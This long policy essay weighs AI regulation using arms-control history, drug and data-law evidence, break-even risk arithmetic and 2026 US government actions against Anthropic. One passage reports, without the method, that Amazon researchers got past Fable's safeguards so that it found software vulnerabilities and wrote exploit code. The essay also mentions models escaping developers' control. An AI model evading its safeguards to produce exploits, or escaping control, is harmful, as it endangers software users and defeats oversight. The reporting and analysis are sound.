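About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume genetic experiments that researchers had voluntarily stopped. They matched the level of containment to the danger of each experiment. Few laboratories could do the work, and many depended on public grants that the US government could withdraw. However, the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and self-regulation by scientists could do little about the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, where researchers were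 beginning to use the same techniques.

Human cloning shows that restraint can last without a binding worldwide treaty. Scientists showed they could clone an adult mammal when they announced Dolly the sheep in 1997, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. The United States still has no federal ban on cloning people. But few people want a clone, the risk to the child is serious, and the scientist responsible would be disgraced. Grace makes a similar point about genetically modifying people, which countries have barely pursued even though it might make them more competitive. China imprisoned a Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies.

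In a 2019 article on arms control for military AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued from the history of nuclear weapons that established norms can slow a weapon's spread, and that organised groups of experts can help bring agreements about. His 2022 essay *Paths Untaken* argues that technological restraint has been more common than people assume.

In the successful cases, experts in different countries mostly agreed about the danger, and states either gave up little that they wanted or received something in return. When a state wanted the technology, others needed a way to catch it cheating. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons and nobody could inspect its laboratories, so the Biological Weapons Convention failed.

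AI in general does badly by these standards, because it promises more wealth and military power than anything else on the list. Some kinds of AI do much better, because no government wants a model that escapes its control or helps terrorists make a pathogen. Agreements against such models are more likely to last than a general limit on AI, provided that each side can check whether the other is complying.

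### The United States and China in late 2026

China already regulates its AI companies, though the rivalry argument often assumes that it doesn't. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess its security and register their algorithms with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, regulators approve chatbots before launch, which is a form of licensing. The rules are mostly about political content, and they exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the public. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, but the government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to Free Press Journal.

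Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier under this system, which supports Abiri's view that requiring approval before release need not cripple an industry. But checking a model for forbidden opinions is different from testing whether it would help someone make biological weapons, and nobody knows how advanced Chinese models would be without the rules.

The two governments have begun to talk about AI safety. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a continuing AI dialogue. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led a first round of talks earlier that month, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

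The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how the first government would show that it hadn't ordered an attack. The governments have not publicly defined what counts as an incident, and Gong wants them to agree on which incidents each side must report. But neither side can learn from an accident report whether the other is showing restraint, which is what each needs to know in an assurance game.

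When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said they should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent later said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI).

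Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account of the meeting named no specific limits on military systems. The article also says that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations, but it is unclear whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

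UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear in December. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Abiri similarly argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

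That would be a modest step compared with the draft treaty in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American reporting threshold, and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. It is meant to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by letting each side see that the other has stopped. The paper argues that the treaty could work technically but accepts that the political will doesn't exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the news agency AFP that even an ordinary arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

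Talks among larger groups of countries have moved slowly. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

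## What regulation has cost, and how to weigh that against catastrophe

Limits on AI development would do some harm even if every rival country accepted them. People would get useful products later or not at all, and companies would spend money on compliance that could have gone into research. Economists have tried to measure such losses from regulating medicines, phone apps, small businesses and nuclear reactors. Their estimates are a guide to AI only where the rule they studied resembles one a government might apply to frontier models.

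### Why regulators may err towards delay

Suppose an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, approves a drug that kills 100 people. Their families can sue, and Congress will want to know who signed the approval. If she delays a drug that would have saved 1,000 people, they die of a disease that was already killing people, and hardly anybody blames her. An official who wants to avoid blame will ask for another trial even when more people will die because of the delay than the trial can save.

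According to a drug industry manager, stricter standards in the mid-1970s led many laboratories to virtually stop research on new drugs and audit their old data instead. The manager is cited in a study quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*.

Institutions outside government can be overcautious too. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman compared how quickly hospitals and other buyers took up drugs introduced between 1960 and 1962. After a year, these drugs made up 14 percent of sales in their categories outside hospitals but less than 6 percent in hospitals. After four years the hospital share had risen to about 12 percent, close to the share elsewhere, so hospitals had been slow to buy drugs they later wanted. Peltzman suggested that large institutions fear mistakes because their mistakes affect many patients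 and attract publicity, though he also thought committees might simply be slow.

The asymmetry is weaker for AI in one respect, because some of the people who lose from a delay are easier to see. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and the company shut the models down for everyone because it couldn't separate them from other users. Londoño (2026) complained in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that such uncertainty can disrupt businesses worldwide that rely on these products. Businesses that used the two models knew what they had lost. The more distant benefits are still easy to ignore, because nobody can identify the patient who would have lived if a researcher had used a better model.

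An AI regulator may also have less reason than an FDA official to fear blame for a bad approval. If she approves a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, she will almost certainly finish her career without anyone learning of her mistake. Meanwhile, a very rich company will complain about every week of delay. She could therefore err towards approval.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

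In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors in West Germany, Britain and many other countries gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide, which caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies. Americans largely escaped because a 1938 law let the FDA keep a drug off the market until it had evidence of safety, and an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. Some American women still took thalidomide because the law barely controlled experimental use, and the company had given the drug to doctors for that purpose.

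Congress responded in 1962 by making the law much stricter. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, the FDA no longer had a time limit for its decisions, and the agency gained control over tests on people. Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that this law was a bigger tragedy than thalidomide, because it would have done little or nothing to prevent that disaster and has since kept beneficial drugs from patients (Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*). They are right that requiring proof of effectiveness would not have helped, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative. But the drug had reached American patients through testing, which the new law did address.

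Peltzman tried to estimate how much the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs. He assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect a larger market, so he used prescription numbers and spending on doctors to predict how many new drugs would appear each year. The model fitted the data from 1948 to 1962 well. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced only 16.

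Having fewer drugs would have been no loss if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman looked for evidence that the law had kept out bad drugs. He found some in the American Medical Association's evaluations. By a deliberately harsh reading, 16 of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960 to 1962 were ineffective or a poor buy, compared with 9 of the 94 from 1964 to 1970. He put the money wasted on such drugs at $17.3 million a year before the law and $3.4 million after it. But he estimated that patients lost far more from the effective drugs they never got, leaving a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

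The main criticism is that Peltzman blamed the law for the whole gap between his prediction and what happened. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list other possible causes. Scientists may have already made the easiest discoveries, better safety science had made testing more expensive, and thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies. To separate these from the law's effect, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had similar companies and lighter rules until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by a factor of about six in the United States and about three in Britain. They concluded that the 1962 law had raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 2.3.

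This is the better estimate. It attributes much of the decline to other causes and still finds a large effect. It is probably too low, because British companies also developed drugs for the American market and so bore some of the cost of the American law. However, the comparison depends on only two years of British data from before 1962.

Both studies measured the cost of moving from a safety test with a time limit to a much broader test without one. They didn't measure the cost of requiring approval at all, since the United States already required it before 1962. Peltzman also left out the law's effects on safety, so the net loss he estimated doesn't count any harm the law prevented.

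Most proposals for testing AI would test only for a few specific dangers, which makes them closer to the 1938 law that stopped thalidomide. The FRONTIER Act is somewhat closer to the 1962 law, because its verifiers would also have to judge a model's expected benefits. Peltzman's result is a good reason to leave that judgment to customers unless the danger is serious, and to give reviewers a deadline.

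### What faster drug approval achieved

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and gave it targets for how quickly to decide on new drugs. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that patients gained the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. It also estimated that drugs submitted under the new system that companies later withdrew for safety reasons took at most about 56,000 years of life.

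That upper limit now looks much too low because of a single drug, the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004. Philipson and colleagues relied on reports that patients, doctors and companies chose to send to the FDA, and such reports miss most cases. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues instead used medical records and estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44 percent of the cases were fatal and each death took away 16 years of life, even the lower figure implies more than 600,000 lost years, about twice the highest estimate of the gain.

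Faster review doesn't deserve all the blame for this, because a slower FDA might have approved Vioxx too. But other evidence suggests that deadlines do some harm. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues studied 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Of the 97 that the FDA approved within two months of a deadline, 14 percent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the rest. Part of the difference may arise because doubtful drugs take longer to review, but hurried reviews would also produce such a difference.

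Regulators can sometimes approve products faster without accepting weaker tests. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Companies still ran large trials but overlapped stages they would normally have completed one after another, and the FDA reviewed the applications ahead of others.

For AI, the Vioxx case is the most important of these. One rare mistake can outweigh years of good decisions, so a regulator's average record is weak evidence of whether its standards are right. The possibility of such a mistake also makes it risky to approve models automatically after a missed deadline, as in Gottheimer's bill, because an overworked office would let through models it hadn't checked. A safer version would let officials extend the deadline if they gave a specific reason.

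### Rules that cover every company

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It required app developers to ask permission before using customers' data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let customers see, correct and erase their data (NBER, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*). *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the regulation caused about a third of apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. It also estimated, using a model of the market, that the regulation would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

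The first of these numbers is probably wrong. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the same time, on a scale it had not attempted before. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which European developers also use, had no similar collapse. Downloads from Google's store rose by about 16 percent over the year, and Europe supplied less than 18 percent of the store's revenue.

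The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because deleting old apps doesn't stop people from making new ones. But Google had also tightened its review of new apps and changed its search results, which may account for some of the decline. The Oxford response accepts that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable. On a cautious reading, the regulation discouraged many small developers, but nobody has measured the effect well.

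*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, has a more convincing design. It examines 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Companies in France face many more labour rules once they have 50 employees. For example, they must create a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share with patents fell sharply just below 50 employees, as if firms were avoiding growth.

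That pattern could have other causes, so Aghion and colleagues looked at what firms did when demand grew in foreign markets where they already sold. Most innovated more, but firms just below the threshold responded much less. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the rules acted like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent.

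The evidence that firms hold back near the threshold is strong. The national totals are less certain because they depend on the model and on data that exclude the largest firms. The rules reduced only minor innovations. A firm with an idea good enough to take it far past 50 employees had little reason to worry about the threshold.

That exception matters for AI, because a company that hopes to build a frontier model is aiming for billions of dollars in revenue. It is unlikely to give that up to stay below the $500 million threshold where California's and New York's heavier duties begin. A compute threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer that planned to use slightly more than 10^26 operations could stop just below that number and lose very little.

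The GDPR study is a poor guide to laws like these because the GDPR applied to every developer, including people who made apps in their spare time. The study is more relevant to the EU's high-risk rules for AI, which will cover many ordinary businesses. If those rules discourage small firms, as the GDPR seems to have done, some products will never be made, and nobody will notice their absence.

### Nuclear power

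People who fear overregulation of AI often point to American nuclear power, where construction costs rose steeply in the 1970s and 1980s. Utilities cancelled many reactors and burned more coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

Safety rules explain only part of the increase. In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the rise in the cost of American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules were only one of the causes. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected.

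The division isn't exact, because a new safety rule can also create more supervisory work. If an inspector requires thicker pipes after workers have installed thin ones, somebody has to redesign the system and manage the extra work. The rule's timing then does as much damage as its strictness. An AI law could avoid most of this by setting the requirements for a model before its training begins and changing them only if tests reveal a new danger.

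### What AI laws cost companies

There is little direct evidence on AI laws, because they are so new. Most of the available figures are forecasts.

The forecasts disagree widely. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that an average high-risk system, costing about €170,000 to develop, would cost another €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation, predicted a total cost to Europe of €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had helped prepare the Commission's estimate replied that the think tank had assumed that companies started with no quality controls. The cost will therefore depend on how much of the required work companies already do.

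Frontier developers were already doing much of what SB 53 requires before it applied, including publishing safety frameworks and testing their models, so the law mainly adds paperwork and legal risk. Outside evaluation could cost more. Anthropic's contract with Accenture, reportedly worth about $200 million a year, gives a rough idea of the price of a very thorough version. That amount would hardly slow a company of Anthropic's size.

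Delay can do far more harm than paperwork. The harm depends on what people can use in the meantime. If officials hold back one company's model for three weeks, customers can switch to a competitor's and lose only the difference between the two. If a rule holds back every frontier model, customers lose the whole improvement.

### A break-even calculation

A rule that delays AI is worth having if the catastrophe it prevents, weighted by probability, is worse than the delay. If Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *C* the cost of the delay, the condition is:

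Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a rule delays advanced AI by half a year, the AI would bring benefits of $1 trillion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, or eight to nine years of world output. The delay would cost $0.5 trillion, which is 1/2,000 of the cost of the catastrophe, so the rule breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

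| Change | Cost of delay | Fall in probability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 trillion | 0.05 percentage points |
| Delay of three months | $0.25 trillion | 0.025 percentage points |
| Delay of ten years | $10 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| Benefits of $10 trillion a year | $5 trillion | 0.5 percentage points |
| Loss of $10 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 5 percentage points |

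The fourth row may be more realistic than the first, because a delay pushes back all the later benefits too. If AI's benefits eventually level off at $10 trillion a year, a half-year delay now postpones reaching that level by half a year, so the total loss is closer to $5 trillion than to $0.5 trillion.

Delays can also add up if each one holds back work on the next model. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could slow each generation of models in turn, so waits of 75 days would total up to 300 days over four generations. If companies instead keep working on the next model while officials take six months to review the current one, the public stays six months behind no matter how many models are reviewed.

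Rules that cause no delay pass the test easily. If five companies each spent $200 million a year on outside evaluation for ten years, the total would be $10 billion. Reducing the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points would justify that cost.

All of this assumes that the rule lowers the risk. Suppose it reduces the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points by making American developers safer, but also raises the probability by 0.25 points by giving the lead to less careful developers elsewhere. The probability then rises by 0.05 points overall. On the original assumptions, the world loses $0.5 trillion from the higher risk and another $0.5 trillion from the delay. In this case, assuming a larger loss from catastrophe makes the rule look worse.

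Uncertainty about the direction of the effect matters almost as much. If a rule has a 60 percent chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only 0.04 points, which is too little to justify the rule. Its supporters could strengthen their case more by showing that the rule won't backfire than by arguing that the catastrophe would be even worse.

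### Objections to relying on small probabilities

A calculation like this can seem to justify almost anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story about an unarmed mugger who promises his victim an enormous reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet today. However unlikely the victim thinks it is that the mugger will deliver, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a positive expected value. Similarly, someone who wants to ban AI could answer every doubt about the probability of catastrophe by naming a larger loss.

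Fixing the loss in advance prevents that trick, and 1 in 2,000 is not a tiny probability by the standards of safety regulation. American regulators aim to keep catastrophic failures of an airliner system to about one in a billion flight hours.

Nobody can measure a change of 0.05 percentage points in the probability of an AI catastrophe. Aircraft engineers can estimate the risk of an accident by combining records of how often pumps and wires fail. AI researchers have no such records for models escaping their developers' control, so their figures are informed guesses, and a small error in one can change whether a regulation appears to be worth its cost.

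The calculation is more useful when run backwards, to find how much of the risk someone must believe a rule would remove to justify a half-year delay. If the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent, the rule has to remove only a hundredth of the risk to break even. At 0.1 percent, it has to remove half. At 0.01 percent, no rule that causes a half-year delay can be justified, because there isn't enough risk to remove. People who disagree about such a delay may therefore disagree mostly about how likely catastrophe is. They could still agree on outside evaluation, which would be justified in all three cases if it removed a tenth of the risk.

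Some risk can be worth accepting. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed the danger of launching a very capable AI system against the other dangers people face while they wait. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept even greater risks, so a developer's willingness to proceed is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable to everyone else.

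### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026) has since made the most detailed case that delay does harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

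He counts only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that without superintelligence they will live another 40 years on average. With it, their risk of death could fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stay there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the probability that a launch kills everyone is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

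The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same reasoning would put the limit at 33 percent. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, whereas most supporters of a pause want to launch later and more safely.

Bostrom therefore turns to the choice between launching now and waiting. People die while they wait, but safety research reduces the risk of the launch. If *p* is the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is:

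*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The table applies this formula with Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400.

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
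| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if research barely reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if research reduces it very quickly. The longest waits make sense when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace.

But Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting by using a death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, a year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. The rates differ because most people are young and will die decades from now, whereas his model spreads their deaths evenly over time. With the actual rate in the formula, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years, or somewhat less after allowing for today's population growing older. Short delays therefore do much less harm than his tables suggest, even for people who care only about those now alive.

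He also considers what would happen if people learned to slow ageing without superintelligence. Fewer people would then die during a delay, and in some of his scenarios the best delay becomes much longer. He says little about how likely that discovery is, although specialised medical AI could lead to it.

His point about when to pause is more persuasive than his numbers. Safety researchers can learn most once they have the actual system to study, so he expects rapid safety progress just after it becomes possible to build superintelligence. He recommends moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Tests make the pause more valuable, because a developer can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. But developers may not recognise the right moment until it has passed, and a developer that loses control of a system during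 testing won't be able to pause.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, push the work into military programmes, let chips and algorithms improve until progress resumes all at once, or become permanent. He sees the fewest of these dangers when a leading developer pauses and uses up some of its own lead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run is a small example. A government moratorium adds the risks of bureaucracy and military exemptions, and an international ban adds the risk that no country will be left to resume the work.

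These are reasons to give a pause an end date and no military exemption, but they don't count against every pause. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that only existing people matter, or that he would endorse this view all things considered. His 2003 paper counted future generations as well and concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Some people would die during such a delay so that people not yet born would be safer, and a government that imposed it would have to persuade them to accept that.

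## Can officials be trusted with discretion over AI models?

A rule that seems worthwhile can still do harm if officials apply it for their own reasons. Critics of licensing fear that a government with the power to block models will use it to reward friendly companies, punish critics or control what models output. This would be the reverse of regulatory capture, because officials would be using the industry for their own purposes. The United States had no AI licensing law when its government forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026.

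### Why discretion invites abuse

Public choice theory, a branch of economics that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped found in the 1960s, assumes that officials, like other people, pursue their own interests, which may include votes, promotion, money or revenge. Such officials can benefit from the power to approve applications even if they never refuse one, because applicants will do a lot to avoid a refusal. The legal scholar Fred McChesney used the term "rent extraction" for one version of this, in which politicians threaten a business with a costly measure and then accept favours for dropping it.

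Suppose an official asks an AI company to delay a model for two weeks, which would cost the company $200 million. The company thinks that if it refuses, there is a 30 percent chance of a forced shutdown, which would cost it $1 billion. Its expected loss from refusing is $300 million, so it agrees to the delay, although no law requires it to. The voluntary process has then become de facto licensing. The official could use the same threat to make the company stop criticising the president.

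A second line of thought comes from writers on the rule of law. Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that governments should act under rules announced in advance, so that people can predict how officials will use their powers. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller added in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that laws should be general, public, clear and possible to obey, and that officials should follow them as written. Such rules restrain bad officials and help outsiders tell an honest decision from a vindictive one.

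Critics who need a government licence can be vulnerable to retaliation. In September 1972, President Nixon said privately that the Washington Post would have serious trouble renewing its television licences. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon, soon contested the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The Post kept both, but only after a long legal fight. Londoño thinks the danger of retaliation is especially high for AI because people use it to create speech.

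### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days from 2 June to design a voluntary review of frontier models. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models to cover. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners". Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

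Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or specify when everyone else may use the model. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that it was unclear what would happen if the 30 days ran out while officials and the developer still disagreed.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected defenders. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

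News Times (2026), drawing on a copy that Bloomberg saw, reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could access either model, and that it threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order also covered its foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

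Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose an export licence requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and thinks the legal theory was at least plausible on its face. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require it.

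Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful about the law. One provision that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but his letter covered foreigners from every country. A customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could reply that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already clearly covered such access.

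On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company promised in the meantime, including earlier government access to its models and safeguards, staff to help official testers, and computing power for government research.

OpenAI avoided a formal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, saying the government had requested this. Altman called this "bad news", according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI released the model widely in July, after Axios reported that the administration had given it the green light. Axios also noted at the time that the White House said it had neither approved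 nor disapproved the release.

### Was it about security?

Rozenshtein reports the government's case as David Sacks presented it, which is that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said the technique could make a cyberweapon work. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

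The partner was Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers got Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and reports that all of them could write the same demonstration. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

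If Anthropic's tests are right, the filter made the public hardly any safer, since an attacker could get the same help from a weaker model. In that case, the government either misjudged the danger or relied on other evidence, which it has not published. Kessler said the government had made its own assessment, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that does such work. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That doesn't quite contradict Kessler, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model, but the government, unlike Anthropic, gave outsiders no claim they could check.

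Several facts are consistent with retaliation. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in April the White House had asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he became head of CAISI, and that some officials attributed the request to the feud.

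Other facts fit a real security concern. The warning came from a company that would lose money if Anthropic failed, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. The government also held back GPT-5.6, and *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats this as settling whether officials had singled Anthropic out. But OpenAI agreed to a request, while Anthropic, by the government's account, had refused one. Officials would have treated the two companies differently whether they wanted security or obedience, so the comparison is of limited help in identifying their motive.

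So the public record doesn't establish the motive. If officials had a good reason for the June letter, they could have removed much of the doubt by stating it.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The evidence of retaliation is stronger in Anthropic's earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its products in Pentagon work.

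Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. She saw no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation under the other law by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

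Without rejecting Lin's conclusions, the appeals judges held that the designation, under the law before them, depended on Anthropic's actions, regardless of its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a military task. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers.

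The dispute is an imperfect test of approval powers, because any customer may decline a product that won't do what it wants. But it suggests that judicial review may not prevent retaliation when a law is broad. A court can uphold a decision under such a law even though another judge has found that officials were punishing a critic.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by early August. On 4 August it told a handful of companies that it wouldn't publish the document, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Other companies had to decide whether to volunteer for a review without seeing its terms. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place.

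In September, the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents. The administration then declined to produce the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

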